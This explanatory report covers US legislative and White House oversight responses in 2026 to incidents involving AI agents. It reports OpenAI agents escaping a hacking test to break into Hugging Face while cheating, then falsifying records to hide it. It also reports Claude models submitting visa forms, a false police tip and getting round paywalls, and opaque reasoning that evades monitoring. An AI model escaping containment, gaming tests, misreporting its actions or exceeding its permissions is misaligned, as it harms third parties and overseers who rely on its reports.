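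Hawley's investigation put more pressure on OpenAI than the Democrats' letters had. As a member of the majority, he could hold hearings and was in a better position to seek a subpoena. His request for documents was also harder to satisfy with a published report than a list of questions would have been. The breach alone does not explain why he acted seven weeks after OpenAI's admission. He cited "new, disturbing evidence" from the company's report and warnings that week from Anthropic researchers that AI might kill everyone. One researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned from Anthropic over its approach to safety.

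On 10 September, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models, ABC News reported. Specialists at those agencies would be better placed than a senator's staff to judge technical evidence, and they could keep it confidential. But OpenAI would still decide whether to grant access, because the request gave the agencies no new power.

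### The hearing without OpenAI

Hawley held a hearing on 30 September and invited Altman, who declined to attend. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only five days earlier, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). It also said it was "deeply engaged with Congress" and looked forward to working with Hawley on safety legislation. Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but Hawley had by then been investigating the company for three weeks, and OpenAI did not send anyone else to testify.

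The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists five witnesses: Chris Painter, president of METR; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University; Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Nobody from Hugging Face or a federal agency testified. Senators therefore heard about the breach mainly from METR, which knew about it through OpenAI's transcripts.

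Painter wrote in his statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information". Correcting the usual description of the breach, he told senators that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of the agents' larger effort to cheat on their tests. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the agents then spent days trying to hide the cheating. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pointed out that many incidents might never become public, which would leave policymakers unable to judge the scale of the problem.

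Hobbhahn supported Blumenthal's worry about unreadable reasoning. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. He said researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English the year before, and that they had no reliable way to monitor it.

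Hawley used the hearing to promote a bill on developers' liability, but most other Republicans on the subcommittee talked about competition with China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared some of this concern. Gallego doubted that China, which tightly controls its internet, would let rogue agents operate unchecked. The senators disagreed about what Congress should do about AI in general, so more evidence about the Hugging Face breach would not have settled the dispute.

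OpenAI's answers to Hawley were due the next day. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI met that deadline, whether it answered Casar's second letter or Blumenthal, and whether Hawley later sought a subpoena. OpenAI had already answered one set of questions by referring to published reports, so even a reply on time might not have contained the documents Hawley wanted.

Outside Congress, fifteen states had told OpenAI to preserve evidence, and 42 attorneys general had opened a broader inquiry, according to The Next Web. On 29 September the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's law against unauthorised computer access. It sought a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, not damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious. If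 a judge lets the case proceed, the group can ask the court to make OpenAI hand over records that House Democrats could only request.

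## The bills that followed the Hugging Face breach

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, House members introduced two bipartisan bills on frontier models. One would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a company to shut down a model. The other would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Members had drafted most of both bills before OpenAI's admission, and the first has an exception for testing that might have applied to the breach. The breach affected the bills' timing much more than their content. Congress had passed neither bill by early December.

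### Proposals that came first

In September 2025, ten months before the breach, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to pass tests run by the Department of Energy before releasing their most advanced systems. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) states that the bill's purpose is to give Congress test results on which to base later rules. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the tests would include outside evaluations and deliberate attempts to find a model's weaknesses. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists a minimum fine of $1 million a day for non-compliance.

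The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A year later, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, apparently this one. The bill's approval requirement applies at release, so it would not by itself have stopped OpenAI from running the internal tests in which the agents escaped.

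In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026 that dealt more directly with internal tests. Most of the draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), concerned subjects such as job training and research, but its first part would have regulated frontier models. Large developers would have had to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan would have had to cover risks from models that a company used only internally, including the risk that a model would get around its oversight, as OpenAI's agents did within weeks of the draft's release.

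The June draft also required developers to tell CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and to tell the police within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. It would have written CAISI into law for three years with $100 million a year, which Anthropic's Logan Graham had asked Congress to do the previous December.

Senator Mark Warner also proposed requiring companies with the most powerful models to submit them to the National Security Agency (NSA) for testing before release. This would have made part of what President Trump's June order left voluntary mandatory. Warner made the proposal before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Afterwards he said the incident was "precisely why we need secure testing" with government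 agencies involved throughout.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) gives two reasons for the bill, the Hugging Face breach and the June suspension of Anthropic's models, in which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". However, the text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The breach therefore almost certainly did not influence the drafting, though the June suspension could have.

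The bill would apply to companies that offer AI systems to customers as an online service and earn at least $500 million a year from them. It would cover only systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. A covered company would have to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users and suspend particular accounts. CISA, DHS's cybersecurity agency, would have 90 days to put these requirements into a regulation.

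DHS could order a shutdown, or something milder, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring;
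- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Examples of a loss-of-control scenario include a system that changes its own safety restrictions, undermines monitoring or gets unauthorised access to its own weights. Lieu's office described the bill as a way to stop systems capable of catastrophic harm, but only the second kind of incident requires any harm. The fourth kind, read literally, could cover an ordinary malfunction. DHS would have to keep its orders proportionate to the incident, so a minor one should not lead to a shutdown, but the bill leaves DHS to decide what is proportionate.

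All four definitions exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they escaped, so the company could have argued that the breach was not a covered incident. DHS could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment when they entered Hugging Face's systems. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", which gives a company a second argument. Some exception is reasonable because developers provoke bad behaviour in tests to study it. An exception limited to behaviour that stays inside the test environment would serve that purpose without excluding escapes.

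The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue a shutdown order through CISA's director after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom would have to agree. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, points out that this would leave the decision with the Trump administration. A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

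Anthropic had no comparable procedure in June, and Congress did not receive the kind of report on that suspension that this bill would require. Supporters also argued that a reliable off switch would help the industry, because customers would trust AI agents with more important work. Lieu's office cited a poll in which 86 per cent of voters wanted developers to be able to shut down their systems. The poll is weaker evidence that voters want the government to have the power to order a shutdown. In a 6 August interview, Lieu said further hacks by AI agents had made the bill more urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

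### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the part of their June draft on frontier AI into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* lists four more sponsors, making three from each party, and describes the seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress.

The new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shortens the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 72 hours, starting once a developer knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead of CAISI. The failure of a model's safeguards would no longer count as an incident, but a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring would.

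Auditing is the most elaborate part of the bill. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Under Secretary. The assessor would judge whether, given the company's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. It would also examine models used only inside the company. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the company at the same time. The company would have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the assessor another seven to decide whether they were adequate. A redacted version of the report would be public.

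METR and Redwood Research had investigated the breach on terms that OpenAI set. An assessor under the FRONTIER Act could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and its report would have to describe any material limit on that access. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident.

Developers would still choose their own assessors and would have reason to prefer lenient ones. The bill tries to counter this with conflict-of-interest rules. An assessor could also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed assessor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so a merely careless assessor would face little risk in court.

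The bill also has a section on emergency orders, which is not among the listed contents of the June draft. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. The company could get a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations up to ten years in prison.

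Several of these requirements match complaints about the June suspension, when Commerce published no standard and set no conditions for restoring access. The bill would also make this section the only legal basis for federal restrictions on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent Commerce from using export controls for that purpose, although officials could argue that an order aimed at foreign intelligence services had a different justification. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issued a final one. The June suspension lasted 18 days, so under this bill, too, it could have ended before a judge considered whether it was justified.

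The text of the FRONTIER Act is stamped 22 July, the day after OpenAI's admission. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) has 21 July in its file name and already describes the emergency power. The sponsors are unlikely to have devised its detailed system of hearings and appeals in a day, so the June suspension is the more likely source of the power. The breach could have prompted the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, since the summary gives no such deadline and changing a number takes minutes.

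### Senate talks and the SAFE AI Act

In September, Senate negotiators debated a different approach, a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Rozen (2026) in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of certain models, with a role for federal courts. Some senators had a separate measure under which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.

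On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate's leaders, citing whistleblowers' accounts and the summer's incidents with groups of AI agents (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The coalition wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits, including of unreleased models. By 29 September, the Senate's bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

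The next proposal came on 19 November, after the election, when House members Sara Jacobs (D-California), Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Developers would also have to disclose how they automate their own research and development, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

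The SAFE AI Act has the clearest connection to the breach, because its outline appeared four months later and Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". But safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks were already in the June draft.

| Proposal | First text | What triggers federal action | Incident reporting | Who decides | Sponsors | Status |
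|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | Planned release of an advanced system | Relies on testing | Energy Department | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | Sent to committee |
| Great American AI Act | June 2026 | Breach of the bill's duties | 15 days, to CAISI | Attorney General, through the courts | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | Draft; frontier part became the FRONTIER Act |
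| Warner's plan | Before 21 July 2026 | Planned release of a powerful model | Relies on testing | NSA would test | 1 Democrat | Proposal |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 13 July 2026 | Covered incident | 15 days, to DHS | Homeland Security Secretary | 1 Democrat, 1 Republican | Introduced 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act | 22 July 2026 | Imminent catastrophic risk | 72 hours, to Commerce | Commerce Secretary | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats | Introduced 23 July |
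| SAFE AI Act | 19 November 2026 | Serious and immediate danger | Required | Federal government | 2 Democrats, 1 Republican | Outline |

### Who would have had to be told

The table below applies these texts to the breach to show how they differ. It counts deadlines from 21 July, when OpenAI acknowledged the attack. OpenAI must have known about the breach by then, so these are the latest possible deadlines. The table also includes three laws that governments had already adopted (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act) and the EU's voluntary code of practice for developers.

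| Law or bill | Who must receive the report | Time limit | Latest date | Does the breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | CAISI | 15 days | 5 August | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours | 24 July | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS | 15 days | 5 August | Doubtful, because of the testing exception |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 5 August | Probably not |
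| RAISE Act | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 24 July | Probably not, and the duty starts in 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code | European Commission's AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 26 July | Uncertain |

The June draft and the FRONTIER Act both require a report for "loss of control" of a frontier model alone. Neither text defines the phrase, but any ordinary meaning of it covers agents that leave a test environment and break into another company. The texts also make no exception for tests.

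California's SB 53 has a narrower definition. It requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, but Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that such a risk involves more than fifty deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The best argument for including the breach relies on a clause about models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI's agents had falsified some records of their actions, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. But the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which would be hard to prove from false entries that were all small-scale.

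New York revised the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, so the act has much the same gap, although its deadline is shorter. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty depends on how "serious incident" is defined. The incident must lead to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a violation of fundamental rights. Theft of data and login details might not qualify. But the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so its drafters evidently thought some cyberattacks would count.

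This uncertainty has probably already affected incident reporting. The institute says OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a site that distributes software written in the Ruby language, and thinks doubt about the law's scope may be part of the reason. It recommends reading the definition in light of the law's purpose.

The date a reporting period starts can matter more than its length. OpenAI's agents first got past its internet controls on 26 May. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force and OpenAI had recognised this as a loss of control the same day, it would have had to tell Commerce by 29 May. OpenAI's security systems also flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, which could have set a deadline of 30 June. Either report would have reached the government before the attack on Hugging Face. But a single automated alert may not give a company a reasonable belief that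 it has lost control of a model, and a company that investigates slowly would get more time to report.

Congress would have learned little even from a prompt report, because the reports would be confidential and lawmakers would get only anonymised totals once a year, starting by January 2028. From those totals, lawmakers could learn how often models escape across the industry, but not how often OpenAI's models do, which is what 29 House Democrats had asked the company in August.

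### Whether federal law should override state law

The sponsors of these bills disagree about whether states should keep their own rules for AI developers. The June draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan released the draft soon after Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

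The override in the FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects but has no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still enforce general laws, regulate how businesses use AI and protect children from it. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois measures as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing state laws would survive.

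Supporters want a single set of rules for the whole country. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says the bill will give developers "clear rules of the road". State laws do vary. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with European rules, finds differences in key definitions and in who should be covered. A company operating in California, New York and Europe could have to meet three deadlines for reporting one incident. But Congress could reduce this duplication without overriding state laws, since SB 53 already allows California to accept a report made under an equivalent federal law in place of one made under state law.

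Opponents fear that Congress would replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but argues that its broad override of state laws would make it do more harm than good as written. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Jacobs promised the same for the SAFE AI Act, calling it "a floor – not a ceiling". But the Senate negotiators' draft would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

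The FRONTIER Act would also override state rules before the federal replacements took effect. The override would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, but Commerce would have 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports, and large developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks. During that time, states could not enforce their own versions of these duties. If Commerce took as long as CISA has taken to implement the 2022 cyber reporting law, the gap in incident reporting could last for years. Sponsors could avoid this by starting the override only when the federal duties take effect.

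For an incident like the Hugging Face breach, the FRONTIER Act would still improve on SB 53, because it would require a report even if nobody was hurt. The stronger argument against overriding state law is that, if the override were permanent, a state could not extend its reporting duty after the next unexpected incident. States have acted while Congress has not, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted in July that only state laws and general statutes applied to AI.

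### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

On 19 November, the same day as the SAFE AI outline, 26 House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, co-chaired by Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat. The caucus said in its press release that the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's similar disclosures had shown that Congress needed to understand these risks better (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

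A caucus is an informal group of lawmakers, with no power to issue subpoenas or send bills to the floor. This one plans to have developers, independent experts and officials brief members soon after an incident. Most of the lawmakers who questioned OpenAI in the summer had to rely on press reports and the company's own publications. Regular access to outside experts could help, though the caucus would still learn only what its guests chose to tell it.

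Seven of the founding members are Republicans, which Smalley considers notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. The caucus also brings together co-sponsors of two separate bills, the AI Kill Switch Act (Moran) and the SAFE AI Act (Beyer).

### The December hearing and existing law

The House Oversight Committee held a hearing on 2 December about hacks that AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others had carried out over the previous six months. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, argued that companies able to build such models were also responsible for securing the systems they ran them on. He said a company could not call its models too strong to control if it left gaps in its own defences. The findings about OpenAI support his argument, since the company continued its tests after its security systems had flagged suspicious activity.

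Morgan Plummer, vice-president of policy at Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked for new requirements that companies test their most powerful models for dangerous hacking abilities before release, report serious incidents to federal regulators, and give independent evaluators enough access to check that safeguards worked. She also wanted evaluators to monitor the pace of development inside the companies.

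Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to establish where existing laws fell short before writing new ones. He mentioned the laws on fraud and theft and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He also doubted that Congress could keep up, because the technology might change completely in the two or three years it took to develop a regulation. The 2022 cyber reporting law supports his concern about delay, since companies were still waiting for its final rule more than four years after President Biden signed it.

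The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fits the breach poorly, however. To convict someone of breaking into a computer, prosecutors must show that the person intended to access it without authorisation. Johnson reports that in many of the known cases, nobody had asked or encouraged an AI agent to break the law. OpenAI had told its agents to solve hacking exercises, and they attacked Hugging Face, unprompted, in an effort to cheat. An agent cannot be a defendant, so prosecutors would have to identify someone at OpenAI who meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Hawley had suggested changing the act to make developers criminally liable for hacks by their agents, which implies he thought the current wording was inadequate.

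Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the nonprofit Abundance Institute, made a better case for existing law. He argued that the incidents resulted from human decisions, because people had built the test environments, given the agents their login details and goals, and overseen the tests. Negligence law can hold people responsible for failing to take reasonable care in such decisions, without proof that anyone intended a break-in. Chilson also wanted the FTC to investigate AI companies for deceptive practices.

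Negligence law could let Hugging Face recover its losses, and the threat of such claims might make developers more careful. But a victim must know about a break-in before it can sue, and must show that it was harmed. The FTC can use its power over deception only if a company has misled someone. Neither would have required OpenAI to tell the government about the escape on 26 May. Existing law can deal with much of the damage after an incident becomes public, while Plummer's reporting duty would help officials learn about incidents that companies have kept private.

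### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won control of the House in the November elections, and at the December hearing they promised new rules and investigations of AI companies. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will chair the House committees and could subpoena the logs OpenAI declined to release in August and the answers Representative Greg Casar said were missing. OpenAI could still refuse and make the House enforce the subpoena, but refusing would then carry legal risk.

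The change gives Democrats less control over legislation. The AI Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act and the Risk Evaluation Act will lapse when the current Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democratic chairs can decide which House bills get hearings and committee votes, but a bill will still need to pass the Senate, and President Trump can veto it.

Democrats also have to settle their own disagreement over state laws. Three sponsored the FRONTIER Act with its permanent override, while Jacobs and Beyer want states to remain free to adopt stronger rules. If Democrats drop the override, the bill could lose support among Republicans and companies that want national standards, but keeping it would lose the groups that supplied much of the outside pressure for a law.

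## White House oversight from August to December 2026

While Congress debated bills on frontier models, the Trump administration made its own arrangements with the developers. In August it showed a few of the companies a confidential procedure for testing new models. In late September six companies signed a public accord on safety controls, and ten days later a new White House task force told all AI companies that reporting incidents was "not optional". In December the six companies agreed to dates for hiring safety auditors. Congress passed no law for any of this, and the task force cited no existing law when it demanded reports.

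### A framework that companies could not copy

In June, Executive Order 14409 directed officials to create a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. On 3 August, SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that developers would soon see a draft at a meeting with the Office of the National Cyber Director. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House the next day and agreed to the framework. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it. Only a handful of companies were present when officials went through the framework.

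People familiar with the meeting described parts of the framework to reporters. It covered closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) that had state-of-the-art abilities and posed a risk to national security. A developer could hand over such a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials from several parts of the government would examine it in a secure environment that logged all access, and the developer's employees would have only limited use of it during that time.

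That last condition was unusual because most proposals for overseeing AI had barely covered how companies use unreleased models themselves. But officials wanted to review models as close as possible to launch. That could be too late to prevent an incident like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while running partly on an unreleased model.

On 9 September, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* reported that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that their models caused before release. Officials had not let anyone at the August meeting scan or photograph the document, so companies were working largely from memory. They still did not know how to approach the government, who would examine their models or which models the framework covered. One source summarised the government's definition of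 a frontier model as "you know what I mean".

The timing probably explains why the framework did not cover incidents. Trump had ordered it in June because of worries about models that were good at hacking, and OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach only two weeks before the August meeting. To add a reporting process, officials would have had to decide what counts as an incident and who investigates it, which Congress had not settled either. The sources mentioned only public reporting, so the framework may have provided for confidential reports. Five weeks after the meeting, a White House official said only that work with the industry to implement the framework was continuing.

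### Complaints from outside the room

Smaller developers worried that a few large companies were shaping the rules for everyone. Many of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the framework appeared to leave these out. Some observers told Nolan that leaving them out would help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Open-weight developers did not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

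The exclusion also covered the Chinese open-weight models that most worried officials in Washington, including those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Their developers were unlikely to volunteer anyway.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, thought the framework might be too weak and objected to keeping it secret. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," it wrote. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to oversee AI in public view. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thought the framework might be too strict, and expected the administration to end up with something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's approach. Neither Thierer nor the advocacy group could prove their concerns because the text was not public.

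Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, partly because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. But that does not explain why officials also withheld the definition of a covered model and the names of the offices responsible for the review.

Some Republicans also wanted the administration to do more. On 24 September Senator Todd Young of Indiana wrote to Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and a member of the National Security Council. Young asked for formal discussions between the council, AI developers and cybersecurity experts, and warned that AI-enabled attacks could hit hospitals and electric grids (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). The request was modest because the council could hold such talks without new powers. Five days later the president signed an accord with the developers that officials were probably already preparing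 when Young wrote.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, and Trump signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to use that term.

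Trump published the text, which fits on one page, on his social network. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks each developer of frontier models to establish:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use, and that prevent it from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways;
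- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

Federal law requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to have a similar structure for their accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. Executives who knowingly certify false figures can go to prison. The Accord, by contrast, created no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves.

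The summer's incidents explain the clause on hacking better than they explain the others. Before the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. In Meta's case, a testing contractor had set up an evaluation incorrectly and given the model internet access, and the model then broke into another company's systems. Outside auditing was an older proposal that had already appeared in the FRONTIER Act two months earlier.

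The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Trump compared the Accord to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, who had lobbied against the June executive order, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start". The Accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, but sets no condition for doing so.

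Self-policing depends on executives listening to the people who find problems. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor and a board committee could make such warnings harder to ignore. But under the Accord both would report within the company, and Mascellino does not mention any promise to tell the government when something goes wrong.

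### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to lead the administration's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. His vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary.

The Force has not publicly claimed any legal powers of its own over AI companies. Ferguson's agency can sue companies for deceiving the public. Michael's department, a large buyer of technology, had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies and Kupor manages federal employment, so neither regulates AI developers. To punish a company, the Force would need an agency to act under a law that agency already administers.

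### Visa applications and a false police tip

On Thursday 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 19 applications for temporary visas in August and one in May. The model used the public form on the department's website. A department official said that staff had processed none of the applications and that the model had not hacked or compromised any department systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

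The next day, Anthropic told the Force about these and other incidents. That evening it published a report that confirmed several of them, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police, but gave no details about the federal agencies involved.

The Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent the police a tip about an unsolved homicide during an automated test. In the test, the model invented example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

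The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect. The police flagged the message as spam and did not pass it to investigators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that Claude models had exploited software flaws on outside servers and bypassed restrictions to get data that websites charged for.

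The visa applications and the tip did little damage, and neither model had to escape containment to send them. Anthropic had connected Claude Haiku 4.5 to the live internet and left a gap in its instructions. But the tip was a false witness statement that could have led detectives to the wrong person, and the model submitted it to a site the public uses to help solve real killings.

The Philadelphia police called the delay in finding and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) puts the delay at two months. Anthropic told the Force that it discovered the incidents in late September, so it did not know about the tip for most of that time. A rule requiring immediate reports would have cut perhaps a week or two from the delay, and only better monitoring could have shortened the rest.

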